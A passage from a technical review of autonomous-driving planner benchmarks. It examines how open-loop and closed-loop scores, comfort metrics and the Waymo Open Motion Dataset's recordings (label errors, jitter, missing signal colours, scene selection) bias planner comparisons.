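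The limited planner's rate is too high, because a real car should be free to exceed its comfort limits in an emergency. A realistic rate lies somewhere between the two planners' rates, and estimating it would need a model of tyres, brakes and steering delay. Sisask and colleagues modelled part of this after their simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds. They limited each vehicle's grip to between 0.7 and 1.3 times gravity, so a car that enters a bend too fast slides wide.

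Hard limits alone do not make a planner drive gently. The re-spaced planner spent about 74% of its steps in the aggressive part of the longitudinal acceleration range and about half in the aggressive part of the jerk ranges. Its reward did not favor driving more softly than the limits required, so a passenger would find the driving close to intolerable for most of the trip. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest combining hard limits with a comfort penalty, which would also influence driving within the limits.

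In these tests, as in other self-play, every car runs the same network under the same limits, and a following car never has to allow for an abrupt stop ahead. Human drivers can stop abruptly, so a planner limited to gentle braking would have to keep a longer gap behind them than it learned to keep behind its copies. In BehaviorBench, the self-play planner's at-fault collision rate rose from 0.5% among copies of itself to 21.2% among replayed cars. Self-play tests may therefore underestimate how much a comfort limit harms performance in other traffic.

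## Audits of whether the scores track good driving

The comparisons so far treat lower error, lower jerk or a higher success rate as better driving. Several research groups have tested that assumption, mostly on four other benchmarks. How well each finding applies to the Waymo dataset depends on how closely the Waymo tests resemble the audited benchmark.

| Benchmark | Scenes | How it tests a plan |
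|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Recorded drives, 15 s each | Open-loop score, plus closed-loop scores among replayed or car-following traffic |
| nuScenes | Recorded drives | Open-loop, usually with plans of 3 s |
| NAVSIM | Recorded drives selected from nuPlan | A simulated car follows one 4 s plan while the others replay |
| Bench2Drive | 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator | Closed-loop, among traffic that reacts |

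### Copying the driver and driving the car

nuPlan's open-loop score is high when a plan's positions and headings stay close to the recorded ones over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers at-fault collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner and colleagues compared the two on 1,118 scenes:

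| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replay | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | 82 | 57 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| Car-following rule (IDM) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives its route's centre line and its own last two seconds of motion. It has no data on other road users, yet it has the best open-loop score of any planner. In one scene it predicted the lane the human driver had chosen, but its small errors accumulated in simulation until it left the road. The car-following rule chose another lane and stayed on the road, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop one.

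A rank correlation compares two orderings, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. For the first six planners in the table, the correlation between the open-loop and replay scores is about −0.77. Adding PDM-Hybrid weakens it to −0.36. PDM-Hybrid starts from the plan of PDM-Closed, the rule-based PDM from the BehaviorBench results, and uses a network to adjust only the points more than two seconds ahead. Because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, PDM-Hybrid drives the same as PDM-Closed, yet its open-loop score is nearly double, 84 instead of 44. The conflict between the two scores therefore partly reflects which planners had been built, and adding one planner can weaken it without improving the driving.

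The Waymo planning tests also score more of each plan than the car carries out. They measure error up to five seconds ahead, but in log replay the car follows only the first tenth of a second before it plans again. Errors at 3 and 5 seconds can still matter as a sign that the planner has misjudged a situation.

Li, Yu and colleagues, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined nuScenes in 2024. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on the ego vehicle's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle plus a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two systems that plan from camera images. Each figure here averages the results at 1, 2 and 3 seconds:

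| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Road-edge contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

A network with no information about the road matches the full systems on the two usual measures. A planner that just drives straight has a lower displacement error than the camera-only version of VAD. When Li and colleagues gave the full VAD blank images, its perception failed completely but its plans hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, the plans became highly impractical.

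The third measure is new and counts plans that touch a road edge. UniAD's plans do this about half as often as Ego-MLP's. The absolute rates are too high because some edges in the nuScenes map are drivable and even recorded drives cross them, but the difference between planners is informative.

About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, so continuing the current motion is a good guess. Waymo's internal camera benchmark has a similar mix, and there too the planner lost more accuracy without its own recent motion than without its cameras. The DIPP and GameFormer comparisons also give each planner the ego vehicle's history, but neither includes a planner that receives only that history, so their 3-second errors of around 0.8 to 1.2 m are hard to interpret. Relying on the history probably helps less there than on nuScenes, because the horizon is longer and the GameFormer scenes were chosen for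 their manoeuvres. On nuPlan, which has an eight-second horizon, PDM-Open's score fell from 86 to 72 when it received only the ego vehicle's history, without the centre line.

### Correlation with a driving score

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the relation by pairing published results from different benchmarks. For closed-loop driving, it uses Bench2Drive's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 42.

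One of their open-loop scores is displacement error. The other is the NAVSIM score, which combines five parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC means no at-fault collisions, DAC means staying on the drivable road, TTC is a check on the time to a possible collision, C is comfort and EP is progress. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so one at-fault crash can reduce a scene's score to zero. Failing the comfort check lowers the score by at most a sixth of a point.

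| Open-loop score | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Displacement error (7 planners) | −0.36 |
| At-fault collisions (8 planners) | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable road | 0.71 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Whole NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

Lower displacement error is better, so a correlation of −1 between displacement error and driving score would be perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.36 as not significant, and the seven pairs of numbers they print give an even weaker one, −0.14. UniAD had the smallest displacement error of the seven methods but the second-worst driving score.

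The NAVSIM score does much better, but eight planners are too few to show which of its parts matter. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. The collision scores also vary only from 97.8 to 99.5, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Comfort was at least 99.9 for all eight planners, so it could not contribute to the correlation. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only collisions, drivable road and progress also gives a correlation of 0.90, as does adding drivable road and progress. Their data evidently cannot distinguish between sensible formulas. The planners also differ in their sensors, networks and training data.

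SafeDrive, a cautious planner, has the best results on collisions, staying on the drivable road and time to collision, but it ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the Bench2Drive rank to that benchmark's 0.7 penalty for driving too slowly. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because they used the version of the protocol that leaves slow driving out of the driving score. Caution could still have lowered SafeDrive's score if the planner got blocked and left routes unfinished.

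Published open-loop tests on the Waymo dataset report displacement error and a collision rate but not progress. The October 2025 release added valid routes, so researchers could now compute a score like NAVSIM's from the public files. That score would deserve more trust than displacement error, though the 0.90 comes from other data and may not hold on Waymo's.

### When planners train on the score

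A score that correlates with good driving among existing planners may stop doing so once developers train on it. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared planners before and after their developers optimised them, mostly by reinforcement learning with the NAVSIM score or something close to it as the reward.

The audit first tested for behaviour that the score leaves out. NAVSIM's original score ignores driving direction, so the audit compared 42 pairs of nearly identical plans in which one plan drove on the wrong side for an average of 8.8 m. The mean scores differed by 0.00002. Optimisation raised the scores of both sizes of the ReCogDrive planner, while their compliance with driving direction fell. NAVSIM's second version closes this gap by making direction a multiplying factor in the score. Waymax has no measure for red lights or stop signs, so training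 on its scores alone would leave a similar gap.

The comfort check in the NAVSIM score almost never changes the result. It failed in 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). One of its six tests can never fail, because lateral acceleration is always zero in the simulated car's motion. The likely reason is that a bicycle model without tyre slip has no sideways velocity at the rear axle, so lateral acceleration computed from changes in that velocity is zero even in a sharp bend. A car could take the bend of 50 m radius from the comfort section at a steady 20 m/s, with a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s², and pass all six tests. Its turning rate would be 0.4 rad/s, below the limit of 0.95 rad/s. The zeros that Meng and colleagues report for lateral acceleration on Waymo data may have a similar cause.

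The other tests rarely fail because NAVSIM scores the simulated drive rather than the plan itself. A controller steers the simulated car along the planned points and smooths out much of their roughness. After reinforcement learning, peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed another optimised planner's planned positions and removed at least 70% of the variation in their direction, its score changed by less than 0.01. Replacing the pass/fail test with a continuous comfort score also did not change which planner won.

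Optimisation does not always make the motion worse. NoRD, another planner trained on the NAVSIM score, raised its score by 0.108 and also produced smoother plans. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of the planner Plan-R1, but its peak longitudinal jerk also rose, by 0.14 m/s³ in replay and 0.21 m/s³ among reacting cars. Both increases are small relative to the limit of 4.13 m/s³, and the plans themselves became steadier.

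The more worrying result comes from 288 closed-loop scenes, drawn from cases where an earlier planner had failed. Zhu and colleagues ran each planner twice, once with the controller and once with "playback", which places the car exactly where the plan puts it. The table lists the change in score that optimisation brought:

| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
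| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five planners, whether optimisation helped or hurt depended on how the simulator executed the plan. With playback, the optimised Qwen-Drive kept planning to slow down, then half a second later replaced that plan with a faster one. It left the road in 111 scenes, compared with 26 before optimisation.

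This finding matters for the Waymo comparisons because their log-replay tests move the car along the first step of each plan, which is closer to playback. A controller might have smoothed out the network's jitter, but in these tests it appears as a jerk of 12 to 14 m/s³. A real car has a controller, tyres and mass, so its ride would be smoother than playback suggests, but it can't be expected to behave like NAVSIM's ideal follower.

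### Comfort scores that rise when the car stops

Bench2Drive uses nuPlan's comfort limits. Its routes are long, so it cuts each drive into one-second segments and reports the share of segments in which all six quantities stay within their limits. A parked car passes in every segment because its acceleration, jerk and turning rate are all zero.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran eight models on all 220 routes and found that this comfort score correlates at 0.97 with the time a car spends standing still. Errors in the code left moving cars almost no chance of passing. The code assumed ten samples a second when the simulator records twenty, which doubled the jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, a 57-fold error, and used a smoothing window that was too short.

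Fixing the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66. The researchers then divided each route into 100 equal stretches, mostly one or two metres long, and scored the share that the car drove comfortably. Standing still no longer added to the score, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

| Model | Time standing still | Original comfort | Comfort by distance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6% | 46.0 | 37.2 | 46.2 |
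| UniAD | 45.7% | 39.3 | 72.9 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2% | 31.7 | 25.9 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8% | 22.8 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1% | 14.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4% | 22.8 | 35.8 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8% | 19.6 | 29.2 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1% | 7.8 | 50.3 | 87.2 |

On the original measure, comfort and driving score have a correlation of −0.73. When comfort is scored by distance, the correlation is −0.42, which could easily be chance with eight models. Speed accounts for much of the remaining negative correlation. Models that drive faster relative to the surrounding traffic are less comfortable (−0.69) and have higher driving scores (0.85), because slow ones get stuck and leave routes unfinished. After adjusting for speed, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of +0.45 between comfort and driving score, which is not statistically significant.

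They conclude that comfort trades off against speed, not driving quality. The evidence is consistent with this but thin. With eight models, an estimate of +0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.9, so there could still be a moderate trade-off between comfort and driving quality. The distance-based score may also exaggerate how much speed reduces comfort, because a half-second jolt affects five metres of road at 10 m/s but only one metre at 2 m/s.

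CaRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest comfort for its speed, although its reward contains no comfort term. Orion and VAD drive at almost the same speed, but Orion has a much higher comfort score and driving score. Planners therefore seem to have plenty of room to give a smoother ride at the same speed without driving worse.

*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), a second paper largely from the same group, covers a wider sample of twenty published methods. It reports the same correlation of −0.73 between the original comfort score and the driving score. The most comfortable method scored 51.5 for comfort but only 30.5 for driving. The team blames the comfort metric and leaves it out of its results. Besides the bonus for standing still, the team objects that the metric's limits come from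 ordinary driving, while Bench2Drive consists of emergencies in which the right response is often a hard brake.

The coding errors are specific to Bench2Drive, but any comfort measure averaged over time is also biased towards standing still, including the average jerk in the Waymo comparisons. Suppose one car drives 100 m in 15 seconds with an average jerk of 1.2 m/s³. Another lurches forward 12 m in three seconds at 2.4 m/s³, then stops behind a parked van for the remaining 12 seconds. The second car's average over the scene is 0.48 m/s³, so it looks much smoother. Dividing the total change in acceleration by the distance gives 0.18 m/s² per metre for the first car and 0.6 for the second, which reverses the order. None of the published Waymo planning comparisons described so far reports jerk per metre, although researchers who kept their logs could calculate it without new simulations.

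### Plans rated by people

Waymo has also tried using human judgments. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released a dataset, separate from the Open Motion Dataset, of 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds with camera images. They searched for rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control, which together make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving.

For each segment, a rater finds the first moment when the critical event is visible. A prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories from that moment, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the rater picks three. At least one must be good, and the other two are usually worse. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency, and may deduct more when faults combine.

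A planner's output will rarely coincide with any of the three, so the score depends on how close it comes. At 3 and 5 seconds, the evaluator divides the lengthwise and sideways distances from each rated trajectory by a tolerance. If $r_i$ is the larger of the two ratios for trajectory $i$, and $s_i$ its rating, the score at that time is

$$\max_i\; s_i\times 0.1^{\max(r_i-1,\;0)}$$

The evaluator averages the scores at the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4. The tolerances shrink at lower starting speeds, as in Waymo's miss test. The sideways tolerances are the same as in that test, but the lengthwise ones are twice as large. For a car that starts at 10 m/s, they are 1.7 m sideways and 6.8 m lengthwise at 5 seconds, so a plan that ends 3 m behind a trajectory rated 9 keeps all 9 points, while one that ends 2 m to the left gets about 6.1.

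Because the scoring is this lenient, a plan that runs into the back of a queue can still get full marks, as in the miss test. The 4-point floor also hides differences between plans, since one that copies a trajectory rated 1 scores the same as one far from all three rated trajectories.

Xu and colleagues describe the relation between the rating and ADE as mild across 19 entries on the public leaderboard. WayNet had one of the lowest errors but a much lower rating than most, while HMVLM had a higher error than many and a rating near the top. The loose relation is probably by design, because the scenes allow several reasonable responses and the recording contains only one.

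The supplement to *WOD-E2E* compares both the human ratings and ADE with simulation results, because disagreement between the two does not show which is better. Waymo's researchers drove the ego vehicle along the rated trajectories in Waymax while the other road users reacted, and checked which trajectory did best on collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar measures. The trajectory that raters scored highest also did best in simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the trajectory with the lowest ADE. Guessing would give 33% if the choice was always among three trajectories.

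This supports the raters' judgement more than the score itself. For a trajectory that a person has rated, the distance is zero and the formula has no effect, so the test gives little evidence about plans that fall between the rated ones. The raters could also see what the other road users did next, which a planner cannot.

The score reflects little about comfort because its rubric covers unnecessary braking but not jerk or lateral acceleration, so a jerky swerve and a smooth one can earn the same rating. Planners are also already trained on it. Poutine, the best of the leaderboard entries that Xu and colleagues describe, used the rating as its reward and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which used ADE, scored 7.56. The two also differ in their training data, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap. The audit of NAVSIM gives a reason to check Poutine's plans on measures it did not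 train on. Applying the rating to the Motion Dataset would require hiring people to judge its scenes.

### The case for keeping cheap scores

Waymo's researchers have published the main reply to the finding that open-loop and closed-loop scores conflict. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained one family of networks at many sizes on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each network predicts the joint movements of eight road users, and its training loss measures how much probability it gave to what they did. As computing power grew, the loss fell along a smooth curve, the open-loop distance measures improved with it, and failures in closed-loop simulation became rarer too. Wang and colleagues give the curve for failures as

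$$\eta(C)=a\,C^{\,b}+K$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $b$ is negative and $K$ is a failure rate that more computing will not remove. If $b$ were −0.3, each doubling of $C$ would cut the part above $K$ by about 19%. Within one such family, a cheap open-loop score would tell a developer which network drives better.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar curve in GPUDrive, a simulator that uses Waymo's public scenes. With more training scenes, collisions and off-road driving decreased and progress increased, for both imitation and reinforcement learning. The imitation network improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes, a fraction of the public dataset. If that holds for other networks, further gains on the public data will have to come from design changes.

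Displacement error has been least reliable for judging design changes, such as GameFormer's interaction loss and DIPP's crude predictor. In the DIPP open-loop test of four planners, the imitation network with the smaller error drove further than the other, and the same was true of the two planners with an optimiser. But the error was not a reliable way to compare the two kinds of planner, because the better imitation network had a smaller 5-second error than DIPP and didn't complete a single drive.

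The Waymo and nuPlan results therefore do not contradict each other. More data and computing power improve a network at everything, so its scores rise on any reasonable measure. A new loss, optimiser or plan representation can improve one aspect of driving and worsen another, so different measures can disagree about whether it helped.

The better argument for keeping the faster open-loop tests is that closed-loop tests have faults too. They take hours per model in CARLA, and the driving score can change by about five points when the same model is run again. The test software can also do part of the driving, as when Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. A baseline that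 ignored its sensors, held 5 m/s and steered towards the route points scored 49 under the standard controller. GameFormer's log-replay tests on Waymo scenes give planners similar help by supplying the recorded route.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends supporting any claim with at least one open-loop score, computed from recorded drives, and one closed-loop test among reacting traffic. The open-loop score is probably enough to choose between two sizes of the same network, and it is the same on every run. Displacement error can be left out when choosing between two different designs on the Waymo scenes, but checking for open-loop collisions is still a quick way to reject a bad plan before running hours of simulation.

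## How accurate and representative the recordings are

Displacement error measures how far the planner's trajectory is from the recorded drive, log replay moves the other cars along their recorded tracks, and comfort results compare the planner's jerk with the recorded jerk. Any error in the recordings therefore affects the scores, and some errors shift a score in a predictable direction.

### Boxes fitted with hindsight

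Labelling 574 hours of traffic by hand would have cost too much, so Ettinger and colleagues used software that works on a drive after it has ended. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe the method, and Waymo trained the software on its Perception Dataset, a smaller collection with detailed labels. It works in four steps:

1. A detector finds boxes around objects in each laser scan, with the help of the four scans before it.
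2. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object.
3. A classifier decides whether each vehicle moved during the recording.
4. For a parked vehicle, a network pools the laser points from every scan and fits one box for the whole recording. For a moving object, another network fits a new box at each step, using the laser points from two steps either side and the detected boxes from up to five seconds either side.

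A car's recorded position can depend on where the car was five seconds later. Later scans help because a car that is half hidden now may soon be in full view. Qi and colleagues counted a box as correct if the volume it shared with the reference box was at least 70% of the two boxes' combined volume. For parked vehicles, 82.3% of boxes were correct when the software used the full recording, and 77.6% when it used only past scans.

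Fitting one box to a parked vehicle also stops the box from jittering. This matters a lot for the Waymo recordings, because *trajdata* (2023), a software package that reads many traffic datasets in one format, counts 53.6% of their agents as stationary. But a car inching forward at a junction could be recorded as parked, because the classifier was trained on examples that labelled a vehicle stationary if it moved less than a metre overall and stayed below 1 m/s.

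### The label-error test

To measure the errors, Qi and colleagues took five 20-second recordings from the Perception Dataset and had three people label each one again, independently. They compared the new labels and the software's boxes with the labels Waymo had already released. The figures are the average overlap for vehicles seen from above, as a share of the two boxes' combined area:

| Distance from the recording car | People | Software |
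|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 91.3% | 90.4% |
| 30 to 50 m | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| Over 50 m | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| All | 88.0% | 87.5% |

The software's labels agree with the released labels about as well as a second person's do. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same recordings, measuring errors in metres, and reached the same conclusion. A detector like those that run in the car during a drive had a much larger average error.

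For two boxes 4.8 m long and 1.8 m wide, an overlap of 87.5% corresponds to an offset of 32 cm lengthwise or 12 cm sideways. That hardly matters for a displacement error of a metre or more, but it matters for collisions, because contact can depend on a few centimetres. If a car passes a parked one with 20 cm to spare, and the near side of the parked car's box has a random error with a standard deviation of 12 cm, about 5% of such passes will register as contact. The same errors can hide a real scrape, but close passes are far more common than scrapes, so overall the errors raise overlap and collision rates. The increase is largest for planners that leave the least room when passing.

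The test covers only 100 seconds of driving. Its averages leave out vehicles that the software missed altogether, and in log replay a planner can drive through the space those vehicles occupied without a recorded collision. The software's average precision for vehicles was 84.5 on the main validation set but 78.0 on recordings from an unfamiliar domain. The test also used no scenes from the Motion Dataset itself. Outsiders cannot relabel those scenes, because the Waymo release includes laser data for only the first second of each window.

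Some objects also have no valid position until after the one-second history. In log replay, such a car appears suddenly, which may explain why Sisask and colleagues found vehicles appearing in front of or inside the ego vehicle in a fifth of the failures they examined.

### Jitter in the recording car's own track

The laser scanner does not detect the car it is mounted on, so the ego vehicle's recorded track presumably comes from its positioning system, not the labelling software. Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, extracted more than 80,000 of these tracks at junctions and checked whether the motion was plausible. They treated any jerk beyond 15 m/s³ in either direction as an error and counted the one-second windows in which jerk changed sign more than once.

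| Manoeuvre | Tracks | Jerk values beyond ±15 m/s³ | Windows with repeated sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a traffic light | 13,397 | 0.22% | 99.2% |
| Going straight at a traffic light | 16,379 | 0.73% | 97.9% |
| Four-way stop | 29,682 | 2.79% | 98.6% |
| Right turn at a traffic light | 3,071 | 8.72% | 98.5% |
| Left turn at a traffic light | 4,730 | 9.26% | 98.2% |

The highest jerk that de Winkel and colleagues applied to their passengers was 15 m/s³. Cars making ordinary left turns don't exceed that as often as one moment in eleven, so most of these values must be noise amplified by differencing. Li and colleagues then smoothed the tracks with a wavelet filter, which separates the slow and fast components of a signal and here discards the fast ones. This removed the extreme jerk values, but in 60% to 73% of the windows the jerk still changed sign more than once.

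The recorded drive's jerk is therefore inflated, especially in turns, and DIPP's 42% advantage over the recorded drive in log replay could be much smaller or absent. *trajdata* supports this by showing that extreme accelerations and jerks are much more common in the Waymo data than in recordings made by drones or fixed cameras.

### Traffic lights with no colour

More than 360,000 of the dataset's windows, about 68%, contain a junction with traffic lights. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) reports that in many of them the data include a light but not its colour. In others the recorded colour is wrong, for example red when several waiting cars set off and cross the stop line. The paper also reports that 71.7% of signal states in the raw data were missing or unknown.

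A test cannot count a red-light violation at a light whose colour is unknown. If colours go missing at random, a count based on the raw data includes only about 28% of violations. Wrong colours can also penalise a planner for driving legally. The missing colours make the small difference between the red-light violation rates of DIPP (1.2%) and UniMotion (1.3%) uninformative. They may also explain why traffic-light data barely improved the 2021 prediction baseline.

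### The helicopter comparison

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the recordings with vehicle tracks they extracted from helicopter video. They filmed driverless taxis and the surrounding traffic from 500 feet over Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in January 2023. They checked the tracks by timing cars past 40 landmarks, and found that the error in distance travelled had a standard deviation of 1.1 m. The helicopter tracks are therefore less precise for positions than the Waymo labels appear to be, but they were produced without Waymo's software.

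The first comparison covers headways, the time between one car crossing a line and the next car crossing it, as cars pull away from a traffic light. When human drivers followed other human drivers, the 110 helicopter headways and the 1,788 Waymo headways did not differ significantly (p = 0.125) on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. When driverless taxis followed human drivers, all seven helicopter headways were close to 2 seconds, shorter than any of the 169 Waymo headways.

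Zhang and colleagues also compared the Waymo headways of human drivers with those that Lin and Thomas published in 2005 for three American junctions. The average was longer in the Waymo data at every place in the queue, and significantly so by a t-test:

| Place in the queue | Lin and Thomas | Waymo recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2.31 s | 2.89 s |
| Third | 2.11 s | 2.49 s |
| Fourth | 1.99 s | 2.15 s |
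| Fifth | 1.89 s | 2.17 s |
| Sixth | 1.86 s | 2.21 s |

Part of the difference from the helicopter data may come from timing cars at different lines. Zhang and colleagues timed cars at the stop line in the Waymo data, but used a different line in the video because some waiting cars had already rolled past the stop line. Suppose two cars wait 1 m and 8 m behind the stop line, the second starts one second after the first, and both accelerate at 2 m/s². Their headway is 2.8 s at the stop line but 2.2 s at a line 5 m past it. The gap between the two sets of taxis could shrink considerably if both were timed at the same line.

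The second comparison covers cars braking to a stop behind another car, with 38 cases from the helicopter and 775 from Waymo. Each case is a time series of the gap, speed difference and speed. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between two cases with dynamic time warping, which stretches one series in time to fit the other before comparing them. To correct for errors in the video tracks, they added known amounts of noise, recorded how the distances grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

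On average, helicopter cases were 0.22 further from Waymo cases than Waymo cases were from each other. None of 5,000 random reshufflings of the distances gave a difference that large. A third comparison, of 13 lane changes from the helicopter and 200 from Waymo, gave a difference of 0.18 (p = 0.0086).

These p-values are too small because the reshuffling treats the 29,450 distances between braking cases as independent. The distances come from only 38 helicopter cases, and one unusual case contributes 775 large distances. Reshuffling whole cases would have been fairer. A further analysis used the Waymo data to estimate the probability of each step of a braking manoeuvre, and reported an average of 0.63 for the helicopter cases. The printed formula cannot give a probability above about 0.26, because it spreads each gap over one-metre bins according to an error of about 1.5 m.

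Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains too few short headways and sharp decelerations. They suspect that smoothing in the labelling software is the cause, but acknowledge other explanations, including newer driving software in 2023, the streets of one city and a different kind of sensor. Smoothing is also a weaker explanation for the recording car, because its own track is jittery. The headway evidence is the most persuasive part, because the braking evidence measures the distance between two manoeuvres, not which one was sharper.

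If they are right, several planner scores are biased:

- **Displacement error and misses** are too high for a planner that pulls away briskly. In sixth place in a queue, a planner with the headway from the 2005 study would cross the line 0.35 s before the recorded car. At 5 m/s that is 1.75 m, almost the whole 1.8 m that the official miss test allows at 5 seconds for a car starting from rest.
- **Progress** as a share of the recorded distance is too high, because the recorded car set off late.
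- **Collision rates in log replay** are too low, because the replayed cars ahead brake more gently than real ones and those behind leave more room.

Simulated drivers that learn from the recordings would inherit the same caution, so reactive simulation does not remove the last of these biases.

### Who drove the recorded car

The recordings mix human driving with driving by self-driving software, and according to Waymo's *FAQ*, nobody can tell the two apart. It therefore isn't safe to call the recorded drive "human", as planning papers do, or to treat it as driven by software, as Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues do. The confusion may have started with the Motion Dataset's documentation, which calls the recording car "the autonomous vehicle".

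A planner that stays close to the recorded drive may therefore be copying an older version of Waymo's software, and one that collides less often than the recorded car has not necessarily outperformed a human driver. The headway comparison is also uncertain, because some of the 169 "driverless" headways in the Waymo data may belong to human drivers. Researchers who need human driving can use the other vehicles, nearly all of which presumably had human drivers, but their tracks are less accurate.

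### Scenes chosen for difficulty

Ettinger and colleagues searched Waymo's larger stock of recorded driving using conditions such as "agent A changed lanes at time t" or "agents A and B crossed paths with a time gap t". They looked for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, turns at junctions, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, close passes and high accelerations. If the searched tracks had errors like those in the published ones, the searches for close passes and high accelerations would also have favoured scenes with faulty tracks, since a misplaced box can look like a close pass and a jump in position can look like a hard acceleration.

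A collision rate on these scenes is a rate per difficult scene. Converting it to ordinary driving requires two further numbers, the share of ordinary driving that is this difficult and the planner's collision rate in the rest, and the dataset provides neither. The conversion can even reverse a ranking. Suppose 1% of ordinary scenes are as hard as those in the dataset:

| Planner | Collisions in hard scenes | Collisions in easy scenes | Collisions in ordinary driving |
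|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| B | 3% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

Planner A would win any comparison on the dataset, yet it would crash more than twice as often on the road.

The difficulty also varies within the dataset. Each scene was chosen for an encounter that happens about ten seconds into the 20-second recording. The standard validation windows start at 0, 5 and 10 seconds and last 9.1 seconds, and the first second of each is history. The earliest window ends just before the ten-second mark, and in the latest, the planner takes control just after it. Only the middle window has the encounter well within the time the planner is driving. The search used to choose scenes also doesn't require the recording car to be one of the two agents in the encounter, so some planners may drive past it.

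### The recorded drive's own failures

In the Waymax comparison by Sisask and colleagues, the recorded drives had a collision rate of 0.61% and a 4.33% rate of breaking the limits on acceleration or curvature. These rates show roughly how much of a score comes from the data.

The collision floor of 0.61% is about 280 of the roughly 46,500 standard validation windows. Neighbouring windows share four seconds, so one bad bounding box can count twice. With 46,500 windows, the sampling error on the rate is under 0.1 percentage points, so a difference of 0.2 points between planners can be statistically significant even though it is only a third of the floor. CarPLAN's improvement over its own baseline, from 2.61% to 2.43%, is about this size. DIPP tests on 100 scenes, where the floor is less than one collision and chance matters far more.

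Researchers could replay the recorded drive first and drop the scenes in which it collides. This would also remove some real close passes, but all planners would face the same reduced set. Subtracting 0.61 points from every planner's result would be wrong, because some planners, such as Gigaflow, avoid some of the false contacts.

The recorded trajectories exceed the acceleration and curvature limits so often that the measure cannot show whether a planner drives more smoothly than the recorded car. Gigaflow's rate of 0.14% is about a thirtieth of the recorded rate, but its simulated cars follow a vehicle model, so they have no tracking noise to push them over the limits.

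## Crash records of driverless cars and the scores

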